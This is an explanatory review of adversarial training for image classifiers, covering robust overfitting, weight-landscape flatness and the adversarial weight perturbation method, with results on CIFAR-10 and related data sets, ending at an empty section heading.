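# Flatness of the weight loss landscape, adversarial robustness and robust overfitting

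## Adversarial training, robust overfitting and the two loss landscapes

Adversarial training aims to make neural networks resist adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed by a small, bounded amount so that the network misclassifies them. It works within limits, but past a certain point the network keeps growing more robust on its training images while growing less robust on new ones. This side effect, called robust overfitting, is mostly absent from ordinary training. Since 2020, several groups have tried to explain it through the weight loss landscape, the surface formed by plotting a network's loss against its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. They have focused on how flat that surface is around the weights at which training ends. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and here it is nearly always cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of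 the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

### The threat model and the training objective

Any claim of robustness assumes a threat model, which defines the changes an attacker may make. Most research on robust overfitting uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The usual threat model for CIFAR-10 lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is eight steps in either direction on the original scale from 0 to 255, which a person will hardly notice. Formally, the perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε with ε = 8/255, where the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry of δ. Some experiments instead use the ℓ2 norm, which limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation over the whole image.

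Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem in the form that nearly all later work adopts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change to the image that makes the loss as high as possible. That highest value is the robust loss. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that make the robust loss low on average.

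No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point inside the permitted box around the image. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values, with the weights held fixed; the sign of each entry shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. It moves every colour value by a fixed step α in the loss-raising direction. If a value has then strayed more than ε from the original, the attack sets it back to the edge of the box, which is the projection in the name. Then it repeats:

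$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where Π is the projection and S the set of permitted perturbations. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 in a box of radius 8, in units of brightness steps. A single step of full size ε gives an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method. Once the attack has produced its perturbed images, the trainer updates the weights by ordinary gradient descent on those images, and when the same photograph comes round again the attack starts afresh against the changed network.

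Only experiments can show how close PGD comes to the true maximum. For five images from each of two data sets, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. Another gradient-based attack is therefore unlikely to do much better, though they grant that isolated worse points may exist. Because PGD can miss such points, robust accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 45.8% of test images under a 20-step attack and 87.3% of unperturbed ones, compared with 95.2% of unperturbed images after ordinary training. Robustness usually comes with such a loss of clean accuracy.

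Two variants of the training objective, TRADES and MART, and one test, AutoAttack, recur throughout the literature. TRADES minimizes the ordinary loss on clean images plus an adjustable penalty on the divergence between the network's predictions for the clean and perturbed versions of each image. MART trains on the perturbed images and adds a similar penalty that is weighted more heavily when the network gives the correct class a low probability. AutoAttack evaluates trained networks with four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, FAB, and Square Attack.

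Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, with plain adversarial training and measured 53.0% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD but 48.3% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack also has a limitation that matters for studies of flatness. It stops as soon as the network misclassifies an image and does not maximize the loss, so it is suitable for measuring robust error but not robust loss (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021, *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*).

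### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, networks are commonly trained for as long as possible, because test performance tends to keep improving even after the network fits its training data perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that doing this in adversarial training harms robust performance on the test set. They trained networks to convergence on four image data sets, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 threat models, and tracked robust test error throughout. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, they trained a wide residual network for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) using a ten-step PGD attack. Robust test error fell to 43.2% but rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling.

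The same pattern appeared on every data set under the ℓ∞ model, as the figures of Rice and colleagues show:

| Data set | Radius ε | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

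The ImageNet row is the least certain because it comes from further training of a network that another group had released, and the final error varied by almost nine points from epoch to epoch. Robust error also rose in the ℓ2 experiments, though the rise on CIFAR-10 was smaller, from 28.4% to 31.1%. Clean error in the main CIFAR-10 run improved a little, from 13.9% when robust error was lowest to 13.4% at the end, so clean accuracy alone would have given no reason to stop training.

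The timing of robust overfitting depends on the learning rate, the size of each weight update. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust test error dropped abruptly at the first cut, reached its minimum shortly afterwards, and then climbed for the rest of training. To test whether the abrupt cut caused the overfitting, Rice and colleagues tried four gentler schedules: a staircase of small reductions over 500 epochs, a linear decline, a cosine curve, and a cycle that rises and then falls. Robust overfitting occurred under all four, and none achieved a robust test error as low as the abrupt schedule's minimum. On SVHN, where training began at the lower rate of 0.01, overfitting started before any cut. They suggest that robust overfitting begins once the learning rate falls below some threshold. If so, the sudden drop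 makes the onset easy to see but does not cause it.

They recommend early stopping as the remedy, keeping the weights from the best point of the run and discarding later ones. To avoid using the test set to choose that point, they held out 1,000 training images and monitored robust error on those. A ResNet-18 selected this way had a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error.

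Early stopping accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods. The published 43.4% robust error of TRADES came from a checkpoint soon after the first learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping, on the same architecture and against the same 20-step attack, reached 42.3%. Comparisons of two methods' robustness or flatness are therefore hard to interpret unless training was stopped by the same rule for both.

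Other standard remedies for overfitting helped less than early stopping. When a ResNet-18 was trained to convergence, robust error was 53.0% or 55.2% with penalties on the size of the weights, depending on the penalty, and 48.8% or 49.1% with two forms of data augmentation. Adding unlabelled images gave an average of 47.1%, though the error varied widely between epochs. Combined with early stopping, the extra images lowered the error to 40.2%, the only clear improvement on early stopping alone. Wider networks had lower robust test error both at their best and at the end of training, but the gap between the two remained, so network size did not explain the overfitting.

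Robust overfitting is also distinct from catastrophic overfitting, which occurs in training against single-step attacks. In catastrophic overfitting, the network becomes robust only to the weak attack, and a stronger attack on the training images immediately reveals the failure. In robust overfitting, the attack is the same throughout, and the failure cannot be detected from the training images.

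### The robust generalization gap

The robust generalization gap is a convenient summary of the problem. It is robust accuracy on the training data minus robust accuracy on the test data. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) reports that a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs correctly classified 84% of training images and 43% of test images under attack, a gap of 41 percentage points. Ordinary training, measured on clean images, leaves a gap of less than 10 points.

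A small gap does not guarantee a robust network, and early stopping narrows the gap mostly by lowering robust training accuracy. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, robust training accuracy was about 60% around epoch 100. The early-stopped ResNet-18 of Rice and colleagues had a robust test error of 46.9%, or an accuracy of 53.1%. This puts the gap near 7 points, a rough estimate because the two numbers come from separate runs. Of the 34 points by which the gap shrank, about 24 came from worse performance on the training data and only 10 from better performance on the test data. A network that guessed at random would have no gap at all. Any result that ties some quantity to the gap should therefore be checked to see whether robust test accuracy changed as well.

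### Two landscapes

The loss depends on both the image and the weights. With the weights fixed, the loss as a function of the image is called the input loss landscape. On CIFAR-10 it has 3,072 dimensions, one per colour value, and each image has its own landscape. An adversarial example is a high point of this surface inside the permitted box. Adversarial training flattens the surface directly because it lowers the loss at those points.

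The weight loss landscape is the loss as a function of the weights, with the data fixed. It has as many dimensions as the network has weights, roughly eleven million for a ResNet-18, and there is a single surface for the whole data set. Computing the robust loss requires rerunning the attack at each new setting of the weights, because the worst perturbation for one setting may not be the worst for a nearby one. The adversarial training objective contains no term that rewards flatness in this landscape, but Wu and colleagues, and later Stutz and colleagues, linked the landscape's flatness to the robust generalization gap.

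In a linear score w·x, sensitivity to changes in the image x differs from sensitivity to changes in the weights w. Changing the image by δ changes the score by w·δ, which depends on the size of the weights, while changing the weights by ν changes it by ν·x, which depends on the size of the colour values.

Both surfaces are often called simply the "loss landscape", so results about one are easily mistaken for results about the other. Recent work by You and Lee, for example, uses the term for the loss in input space. To assess flatness, they plot cross-entropy on a 50-by-50 grid of perturbations of one image, with one axis along the input gradient and the other in a random direction. They then compute the steepest curvature around each of 1,000 test images and average it. The works they cite for a link between flatness and robustness also concern input space, so their argument is consistent.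 But their flatter landscapes do not support the claim about weights, because You and Lee measured flatness with respect to inputs.

### Why flat minima might generalize

In 1997, long before adversarial training, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that flatness in weight space helps a network on new data. They argued that weights at a flat minimum need less precision, so they take fewer bits to describe, and that models with a shorter description length should generalize better.

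Most papers on robustness use a more visual version of the argument. The training data and the test data are different samples, so their loss surfaces have slightly different minima. Training finds a minimum of the training loss, but the network's performance depends on the test loss at the same weights. Suppose there is a single weight w, the training loss is ½hw², and the test loss is the same curve shifted sideways by 0.1. At the trained weight, w = 0, the test loss is ½h(0.1)², which is 0.005 for a flat curve with h = 1 and 0.5 for a sharp one with h = 100.

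The number h is the second derivative, or curvature. With many weights, its counterpart is the Hessian, the matrix H of all second derivatives of the loss. A small change ν in the weights from a minimum θ raises the loss by about ½νᵀHν. The largest eigenvalue of H is the curvature in the steepest direction, and the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, is the total curvature over all directions. Researchers use either one to measure sharpness.

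The argument assumes that the shift between the two curves is the same size in the sharp and flat cases. If the sharp curve moved by only 0.01, its test loss would also be 0.005. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether real networks behave as the sketch suggests. The best-known early ones are by Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks in two ways, computing each update either from 256 examples or from a tenth of the training data. Computing the Hessian's eigenvalues took too much computation, so they searched a small box around the final weights for the highest loss and used the relative rise as their measure of sharpness. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, large batches lowered test accuracy from 80.0% to 77.3% and raised sharpness from about 29 to about 707.

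Keskar and colleagues stress, however, that test accuracy in their runs did not peak and then decline, and that early stopping would not have helped. The classic evidence for flat minima therefore concerns a different problem from the overfitting that Rice and colleagues describe, and linking flatness to robust overfitting required separate evidence.

### The rescaling objection

Unlike a change of eight brightness steps in an image, a change of 0.1 in a weight has no fixed meaning across networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) bases a serious objection on this. Most image networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. One can therefore multiply all the weights of one layer by 10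 and divide those of the next by 10 without changing the function the network computes.

The smallest possible case has one hidden unit and two weights, with output θ₂ · max(0, θ₁x). The only training example has input 1 and target 1, and the loss is half the squared error, which is ½(θ₁θ₂ − 1)² for positive weights. The weights (θ₁, θ₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are both minima with zero loss, and they give the same output for every input.

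| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to the second weight | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Loss after raising the second weight by 10% | 0.005 | 0.005 |

By the first two measures, the second network is fifty or a hundred times sharper, although the two networks give the same outputs on any data. Dinh and colleagues prove more generally that any minimum of such a network with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. If sharpness is measured instead by the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum, every minimum is infinitely flat. They do not deny that flat minima found in practice often generalize well, but they conclude that flatness explains nothing until the units for measuring it are specified.

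One reply, from *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020), is that rescaling can make a flat minimum sharp but cannot make a sharp one arbitrarily flat, because it leaves the ratios of curvature within a layer unchanged. In the example, no rescaling of the two weights brings the largest eigenvalue below 2. But this reply helps little with the networks discussed here, because ResNets use batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard spread, so the overall size of the weights before it doesn't affect the function. Dinh and colleagues show that with weight normalization, a closely related technique, a minimum can be made arbitrarily flat as well as arbitrarily sharp, and they expect batch normalization to behave similarly.

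The better answer, shown in the last row of the table, is to make the perturbation a fixed percentage of the weight, so that rescaling cancels out. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) use this approach to plot the landscape in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. They draw a random direction in weight space, then scale its part for each filter (the group of weights that produces one output channel) to the same norm as the corresponding filter in the network.

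Their experiments show that plots can mislead without this step. They trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with batch sizes of 128 and 8,192. Along the straight line between the two solutions, the small-batch solution looked flat and the large-batch one sharp. When they added weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, the small-batch solution looked sharper but still had the lower test error. The apparent sharpness reflected the size of the weights. With normalized directions, the large-batch solutions were again sharper, as the theory predicts, but only modestly, which suggests some caution about the very large differences that Keskar and colleagues had reported.

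Studies of robust overfitting mostly normalize layer by layer. Stutz and colleagues allow any perturbation ν whose part in each layer l satisfies

$$\|\nu^{(l)}\|_2 \le \xi\,\|w^{(l)}\|_2$$

where w⁽ˡ⁾ are the weights of that layer and ξ is a fixed fraction. They checked the effect on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Its largest Hessian eigenvalue was 1,990, fell to 505 when they scaled the network up by a factor of two and rose to 7,936 when they scaled it down by the same factor, with no change in robustness. Their normalized plots of the three versions coincide.

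The measure of Keskar and colleagues is only partly immune to the objection. Stutz and colleagues also hold that it was already immune, because its search box grows with the weights. But the half-width of the box for a weight x is ε(|x| + 1), which stays close to ε for weights much smaller than one. With ε = 0.05 in the two-weight example, the highest loss in the box is about 0.022 for (1, 1) and about 0.20 for (10, 0.1).

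*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization for deep neural networks* (2021) notes that the newer scale-invariant measures are invariant only to rescaling of whole layers. Layer-wise normalization therefore does not correct for rescaling a single unit. For example, a layer might have two units whose incoming weights are both 1. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but increases the layer's norm from 1.41 to 10.05. A perturbation of 1% of the norm, if it falls entirely on the second unit's incoming weight, then changes that weight by 10% instead of 1.4%.

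## Adversarial weight perturbation (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020)

The classic evidence linking flat minima to better generalization came from ordinary training, and two groups that looked for the same pattern in adversarially trained networks did not find it. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang attributed this to how those groups had plotted the loss landscape. With a corrected plot, they found that sharper landscapes were associated with larger robust generalization gaps, and they used this finding to develop a training method called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). AWP suppresses robust overfitting in most settings, but it is much less clear that it does so by flattening the landscape.

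### Plotting the robust loss

Wu and colleagues take a trained network with weights w and draw a random direction d in weight space, normalized filter by filter as in the plots of Li and colleagues. They then plot the robust loss as the weights move along that direction:

$$g(\alpha) = \rho(w + \alpha d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_p \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_{w+\alpha d}(x_i'),\, y_i\big)$$

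Here ρ is the robust loss averaged over n training images, f is the network and ℓ is the cross-entropy. At α = 0 the weights are the trained ones, and at α = 1 every filter has moved by a distance equal to its own norm. At each value of α, Wu, Xia and Wang run a new PGD attack against the network with the shifted weights before recording the loss.

The earlier groups ran the attack once, against the unshifted network, and reused the same perturbed images along the whole curve. This underestimates the loss, because the worst perturbation for one set of weights is permitted for another set but is usually not the worst. The resulting curve meets the one obtained by rerunning the attack at each point when α = 0 and lies at or below it elsewhere, so the network looks flatter than it is.

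The error can even reverse the direction of the effect. For example, if a linear score has weights (1, 0.1) and a higher score favours the correct class, the most damaging perturbation lowers both inputs by ε and the score by 1.1ε. Shifting the second weight by −0.3 gives (1, −0.2). The old perturbation then lowers the score by only 0.8ε, because lowering the second input now raises the score, while a fresh attack lowers it by 1.2ε. Reusing the old inputs therefore makes the shift appear to weaken an attack that it actually strengthens.

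To check whether the choice of direction mattered, Wu and colleagues repeated the plot for ten random directions and got curves of nearly the same shape. Plots over two directions at once gave the same order for the checkpoints from epochs 100 and 200, but each took about four days on one graphics card, compared with two hours for a single direction.

The plots don't give a numerical measure of flatness, so readers must compare the curves by eye. Stutz and colleagues later supplied numerical measures. A random direction also shows only average curvature. Near a minimum, a random shift of length r raises the loss by about r²·tr(H)/(2D) on average, where tr(H) is the trace of the Hessian and D is the number of weights. With D around eleven million, a network could have a few very steep directions and still produce an almost level plot.

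### Sharpness and the gap

In the main run, which produced the 41-point gap, the learning rate was cut at epochs 100 and 150, and robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103 of 200. Plots of the weight loss landscape every 20 epochs show a flat curve before the peak and a steadily sharper one after it, as the gap widened. The same sequence appeared with two other architectures, on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and under an ℓ2 threat model. On SVHN, robust accuracy peaked and the sharpening began around epoch 10.

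Changing the learning-rate schedule changed when the gap opened and the landscape sharpened, but the two still happened together, after about epoch 120 with a cosine schedule and about epoch 175 with a cyclic one. The learning rate at those points was about 0.035 and 0.042, respectively, according to the formulas Wu and colleagues give for the schedules. The paper prints the values as 0.34 and 0.16, which do not fit the formulas. The onset came at nearly the same calculated rate under two very different schedules, which gives some support to the suggestion by Rice and colleagues that robust overfitting starts when the learning rate drops below a threshold.

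However, timing within a run is weak evidence for a causal link. After the learning rate drops, the training loss falls and the network grows more confident on its training images, so many quantities will change along with the gap over those epochs. The curves also start at different heights, because a network that fits its training images better has a lower loss at α = 0. If two curves end at similar heights, the one that starts lower must rise more steeply.

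A comparison across training methods avoids part of this problem. Wu and colleagues trained the same architecture with TRADES, MART, early stopping and robust self-training (RST), which uses an ordinary network to label extra unlabelled images and then applies TRADES to all the images. All four gave a flatter landscape and a smaller gap than plain adversarial training. The flatter a method's landscape, the smaller its gap, although the comparison covers only five networks.

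The early-stopped network had the flattest landscape and the smallest gap of the five, yet it was not the most robust on test images. Wu and colleagues attribute this to its low robust training accuracy, a result of stopping early. They conclude that a flat landscape narrows the gap but improves test robustness only if robust training accuracy is also high.

### The training method

AWP adds the sharpness of the landscape to the training objective. The sum of the robust loss and its rise under a weight perturbation v is ρ(w) + [ρ(w + v) − ρ(w)], which is simply ρ(w + v). Choosing the most harmful v gives

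$$\min_{w}\; \max_{v}\; \rho(w+v) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|w_l\| \ \text{ for every layer } l$$

The constant γ, typically half a percent or one percent, limits the perturbation relative to each layer's weights. For each batch of images, training proceeds as follows:

1. Attack the images with ten PGD steps against the current weights w.
2. Hold the perturbed images fixed, compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to the weights, and move each layer uphill until the shift reaches γ times the layer's norm. This gives v.
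3. Compute the gradient of the loss again on the same images, now at the shifted weights w + v.
4. Return to w and apply that gradient there.

The resulting update, with learning rate η, is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla \rho(w+v)$$

Each image has its own pixel perturbation, chosen to increase the loss on that image, while the whole batch shares one weight perturbation. Wu and colleagues therefore regard the two perturbations as complementary. Sharpness-aware minimization, published the same year, uses nearly the same update on clean images.

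For a small γ, one can see what the objective rewards by expanding it to first order:

$$\rho(w+v) \approx \rho(w) + \gamma \sum_l \|w_l\|\,\|\nabla_{w_l}\rho(w)\|$$

AWP thus penalizes the length of each layer's gradient. Curvature enters only in the next term of the expansion, which dominates only where the gradient is close to zero. The gradient on a single batch is rarely that small while the network still misclassifies many attacked images. Describing AWP as a search for flat minima is therefore slightly misleading, since for most of training it acts on slope as well as curvature.

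AWP adds little computation. Plain adversarial training needs ten passes through the network for the attack and one for the update. AWP adds one more, which should increase computation by about 9%, and Wu and colleagues measured an overhead of about 8%. Taking five or ten steps to find v, or alternating two or three times between attacking the images and perturbing the weights, barely improved robustness.

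### What AWP achieved

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training reached 52.79% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at its best epoch and ended at 44.44%. With AWP, it reached 55.39% and ended at 54.73%, so the drop shrank from 8.4 points to 0.7. Most of AWP's 10.3-point advantage at the end of training comes from reducing robust overfitting. When both networks are stopped at their best epoch, the advantage is 2.6 points. None of the weight penalties and data augmentations that Rice and colleagues had tried raised best-epoch accuracy by more than a tenth of a point.

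Results on CIFAR-100 were similar, with final robust accuracy rising from 20.82% to 30.28%. On SVHN, however, robust accuracy still fell with AWP, from 59.12% to 55.87% under the ℓ∞ model and from 72.57% to 67.73% under the ℓ2 model. The ℓ2 fall of 4.8 points was larger than the 1.8 points without AWP, although both ℓ2 figures were higher with AWP than without it. Stutz and colleagues found that AWP avoided robust overfitting altogether in their own CIFAR-10 runs.

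The gain on CIFAR-10 came with a drop in clean accuracy, from 85.57% to 82.00% at the best checkpoint and from 84.56% to 81.11% at the last. Clean accuracy fell less on CIFAR-100 and did not fall on SVHN or in the ℓ2 experiments.

Wu and colleagues then added AWP to five methods on wide residual networks, two of which (pre-training and RST) use additional data. Each cell gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 without and with AWP:

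| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust, 20-step PGD | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.07 → 85.57% | 56.10 → 58.14% | 52.60 → 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65 → 85.36% | 56.33 → 59.27% | 53.08 → 56.17% |
| MART | 84.17 → 84.43% | 58.56 → 60.68% | 51.10 → 54.23% |
| Pre-training | 87.89 → 88.33% | 57.37 → 61.40% | 54.92 → 57.39% |
| RST | 89.69 → 88.25% | 62.60 → 63.73% | 59.53 → 60.05% |

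With AWP, clean accuracy on these larger networks fell for plain training and RST and rose for the other three methods. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose in every row, so AWP did not merely make PGD fail. The gain is smallest for RST, at half a point, perhaps because the extra images had already reduced overfitting. All the PGD figures come from the checkpoint that did best on the test set, which slightly favours every method. Because the methods without AWP are also measured at their best checkpoint, the table compares AWP with early stopping and leaves out AWP's larger benefit at the end of training.

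### The size and direction of the perturbation

AWP depends on a well-chosen γ. Both plain adversarial training and TRADES improved for γ between 0.001 and 0.005. (The paper gives the γ for the 55.39% result as 0.01 in one place and 0.005 in another.) A larger γ always made the landscape flatter and the gap smaller. But at γ = 0.02, the largest value in this comparison, robust accuracy had fallen on both training and test images, so the flattest network was not the most robust, as with early stopping.

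The direction of the perturbation matters more than its size. Wu and colleagues compared AWP with random weight perturbations on an already trained network. A random perturbation raised the robust loss noticeably only at γ = 1, when it was as large as the weights. An adversarial one raised it far more at γ = 0.005. This is expected in a space of eleven million dimensions, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient and meets only average curvature.

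Wu, Xia and Wang also trained networks with random weight perturbations from start to finish. Up to γ = 0.3, neither the landscape nor test robustness changed much. From 0.6 upwards, the landscape flattened but robustness fell. At γ = 1, random perturbation produced about the same flatness as AWP did at γ = 0.005, with much lower robustness on the training images and lower robustness on the test images. Two networks can therefore look equally flat on this plot and differ widely in robustness, depending on how much the flattening reduced their robustness on the training images.

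### The PAC-Bayes argument

Wu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why AWP should work, borrowed from *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017). It rests on a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee about the test error of a network with random noise in its weights. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data, it takes the form

$$\text{expected test error} \;\le\; \rho(w) + \big\{\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)] - \rho(w)\big\} + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathrm{KL} + \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\Big)}$$

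In this formula, ρ is the robust training error, between 0 and 1, and u is Gaussian noise added to the weights, with standard deviation σ for each weight. The term in braces is the average rise in error under that noise, a measure of sharpness. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of noisy weights differs from a prior, a distribution chosen before seeing the data. The prior here is a Gaussian centered at zero, also with standard deviation σ.

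Wu and colleagues set σ to a fixed multiple of the weights' length, σ = c‖w‖. The last term is then constant, so the gap depends only on sharpness. AWP minimizes the worst-case rise within its ball. This is at least as large as the average rise for noise that stays inside the ball, so they conclude that AWP controls the bound.

Wu, Xia and Wang give the KL term as 1/(2c), but it should be 1/(2c²). The divergence between two Gaussians of equal width σ whose centres lie ‖w‖ apart is ‖w‖²/(2σ²), which equals 1/(2c²) when σ = c‖w‖. The missing square matters because the term, though constant either way, is very large for noise on the scale that AWP uses.

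CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Independent noise of standard deviation σ in each of the network's D weights has a total length of about σ√D, here roughly 3,300σ. To keep that length within half a percent of ‖w‖, c must be about 0.0000015. Substituting c = γ/√D gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{D}{2\gamma^2} = \frac{11{,}000{,}000}{2 \times 0.005^2} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{11}$$

and the last term of the bound comes to 4√(2.2 × 10¹¹ / 50,000), or about 8,400. The bound then guarantees that an error rate, which can't exceed 1, is below 8,400. Even the misprinted formula would give about 10. *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (2022) contains the same expression, D/(2σ²), for noise of total length σ around weights of length one, so the corrected formula is standard.

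A better prior reduces the last term, but not enough. The bound in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) uses a prior whose width can differ from that of the noise and is chosen to minimize the divergence. The divergence is then (D/2)·ln(1 + 1/γ²), about 58 million, and the last term falls to about 137. With the smaller constants of the bound for normalization layers, the last term would be about 24.

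The original bound also needs too much noise to be informative. Its last term drops below 1 only when c exceeds about 0.013, at which point the noise vector is about 42 times as long as the weight vector. Noise that large would destroy everything the network has learned, and the sharpness term would be as bad as it could be. A prior centred somewhere more informative than zero might do better, but the argument for AWP does not use one. The claim that the bound "theoretically justifies why AWP works" therefore fails, and the case for the method has to rest on experiments.

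### Flattening or limited fitting?

AWP flattens the landscape and also makes it harder for the network to fit its training images, because each update follows a step that worsens the network's performance on the current batch. Two papers from one group suggest that this second effect, rather than the flattening, prevents robust overfitting.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, varied the strength of the attack used in training. With a small radius ε, there was no robust overfitting, and most training images had a low loss even after the attack. With a large radius, there was clear overfitting, and the training set contained both low-loss and high-loss images. To find out which kind was responsible, they removed images from training according to their loss. Leaving out the high-loss images from epoch 100 onward did not stop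 the overfitting, but leaving out the low-loss images did, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Most of the harm came from images whose loss had become low only after the first learning-rate cut.

They think that as the network grows more robust, the attacks on some images become too weak for the network to learn anything useful from them, and fitting those images further does damage. They note that Dong and colleagues, also in 2022, had instead blamed memorization of the high-loss images.

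Throwing away images wastes data, so Yu and colleagues designed two ways to keep every image while preventing the network from fitting it closely. Both act only on images whose loss is below 1.5, which means that the network gives the correct class a probability above 22%. Loss scaling multiplies the loss of such an image until it equals 1.5, which enlarges its gradient and makes each update overshoot. It involves no weight perturbation. The other variant applies an AWP-style perturbation, but computes it from the low-loss images alone. Their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

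| Training method | PGD, best | PGD, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.29% | 44.43% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| AWP | 55.54% | 54.64% | 49.94% | 49.69% |
| Loss scaling | 56.90% | 56.87% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| Weight perturbation for low-loss images | 58.48% | 57.65% | 50.70% | 50.32% |

Under PGD, loss scaling eliminates robust overfitting and gives higher robustness than AWP, without any attempt to flatten the weight landscape. But measured robustness falls by half under AutoAttack, because the network had become hard for PGD to attack without becoming robust. Yu and colleagues expected this weakness and acknowledge it. Robustness also declines little during training under AutoAttack, but it starts at 28% and so has less room to fall. Loss scaling is therefore poor evidence that limiting the fit produces robustness, and the removal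 experiments better support Yu and colleagues' diagnosis.

The same group tested AWP more directly in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022). They first varied the perturbation size from an eighth of the usual γ to eight times it. The best robust accuracy improved somewhat at small sizes and then fell sharply, and they attribute AWP's benefit mainly to suppressing overfitting. They then computed the perturbation from only some of the images in each batch. Using only the low-loss images eliminated robust overfitting, while using only the high-loss ones did not suppress it and made robustness worse.

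Perturbing the weights for high-loss images did not help, which suggests that not just any flattening of the landscape is enough. Their improved method perturbs the weights only for images with a loss below 1.7, and stops when none is left below that value. It reached 58.55% under PGD, compared with 55.54% for AWP. The advantage is likely to be smaller against better attacks. On a wide residual network, the new method led AWP by 4.3 points under PGD but by only 0.8 under Carlini–Wagner, another strong attack.

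Measurements of the training fit support the same conclusion. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) tracked the training losses of a ResNet-18 trained with weight perturbation. After 200 epochs, the network gave the correct class an average probability of only about 0.4 on its training data, and just 20% of the images had a loss below 0.5, so it fitted the training set loosely even at the end of training.

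When Yu and colleagues restricted weight perturbation to low-loss images, clean accuracy at the end of training was 84.77%, almost the same as the 84.72% of plain adversarial training. Perturbing the weights therefore need not reduce clean accuracy if the perturbation excludes high-loss images. How much AWP reduces clean accuracy relative to an early-stopped network is also uncertain, because the best checkpoint of plain training had a clean accuracy of 82.11% in their runs, 3.5 points below the figure Wu and colleagues reported for a nearly identical set-up.

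These results don't rule out flatness as an explanation. Yu and colleagues did not plot the weight landscape of the networks they trained without low-loss images, and those networks may well have been flatter too. Low-loss images could also be the ones whose loss rises sharply when the weights change, in which case protecting them and flattening the landscape would be much the same thing. The removal experiments show that explicit flattening is unnecessary, and the experiments with high-loss images show that perturbing weights is not sufficient. Limited fitting directly explains both results, as well as why the early-stopped network of Wu and colleagues was so flat.

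### AWP in 2026

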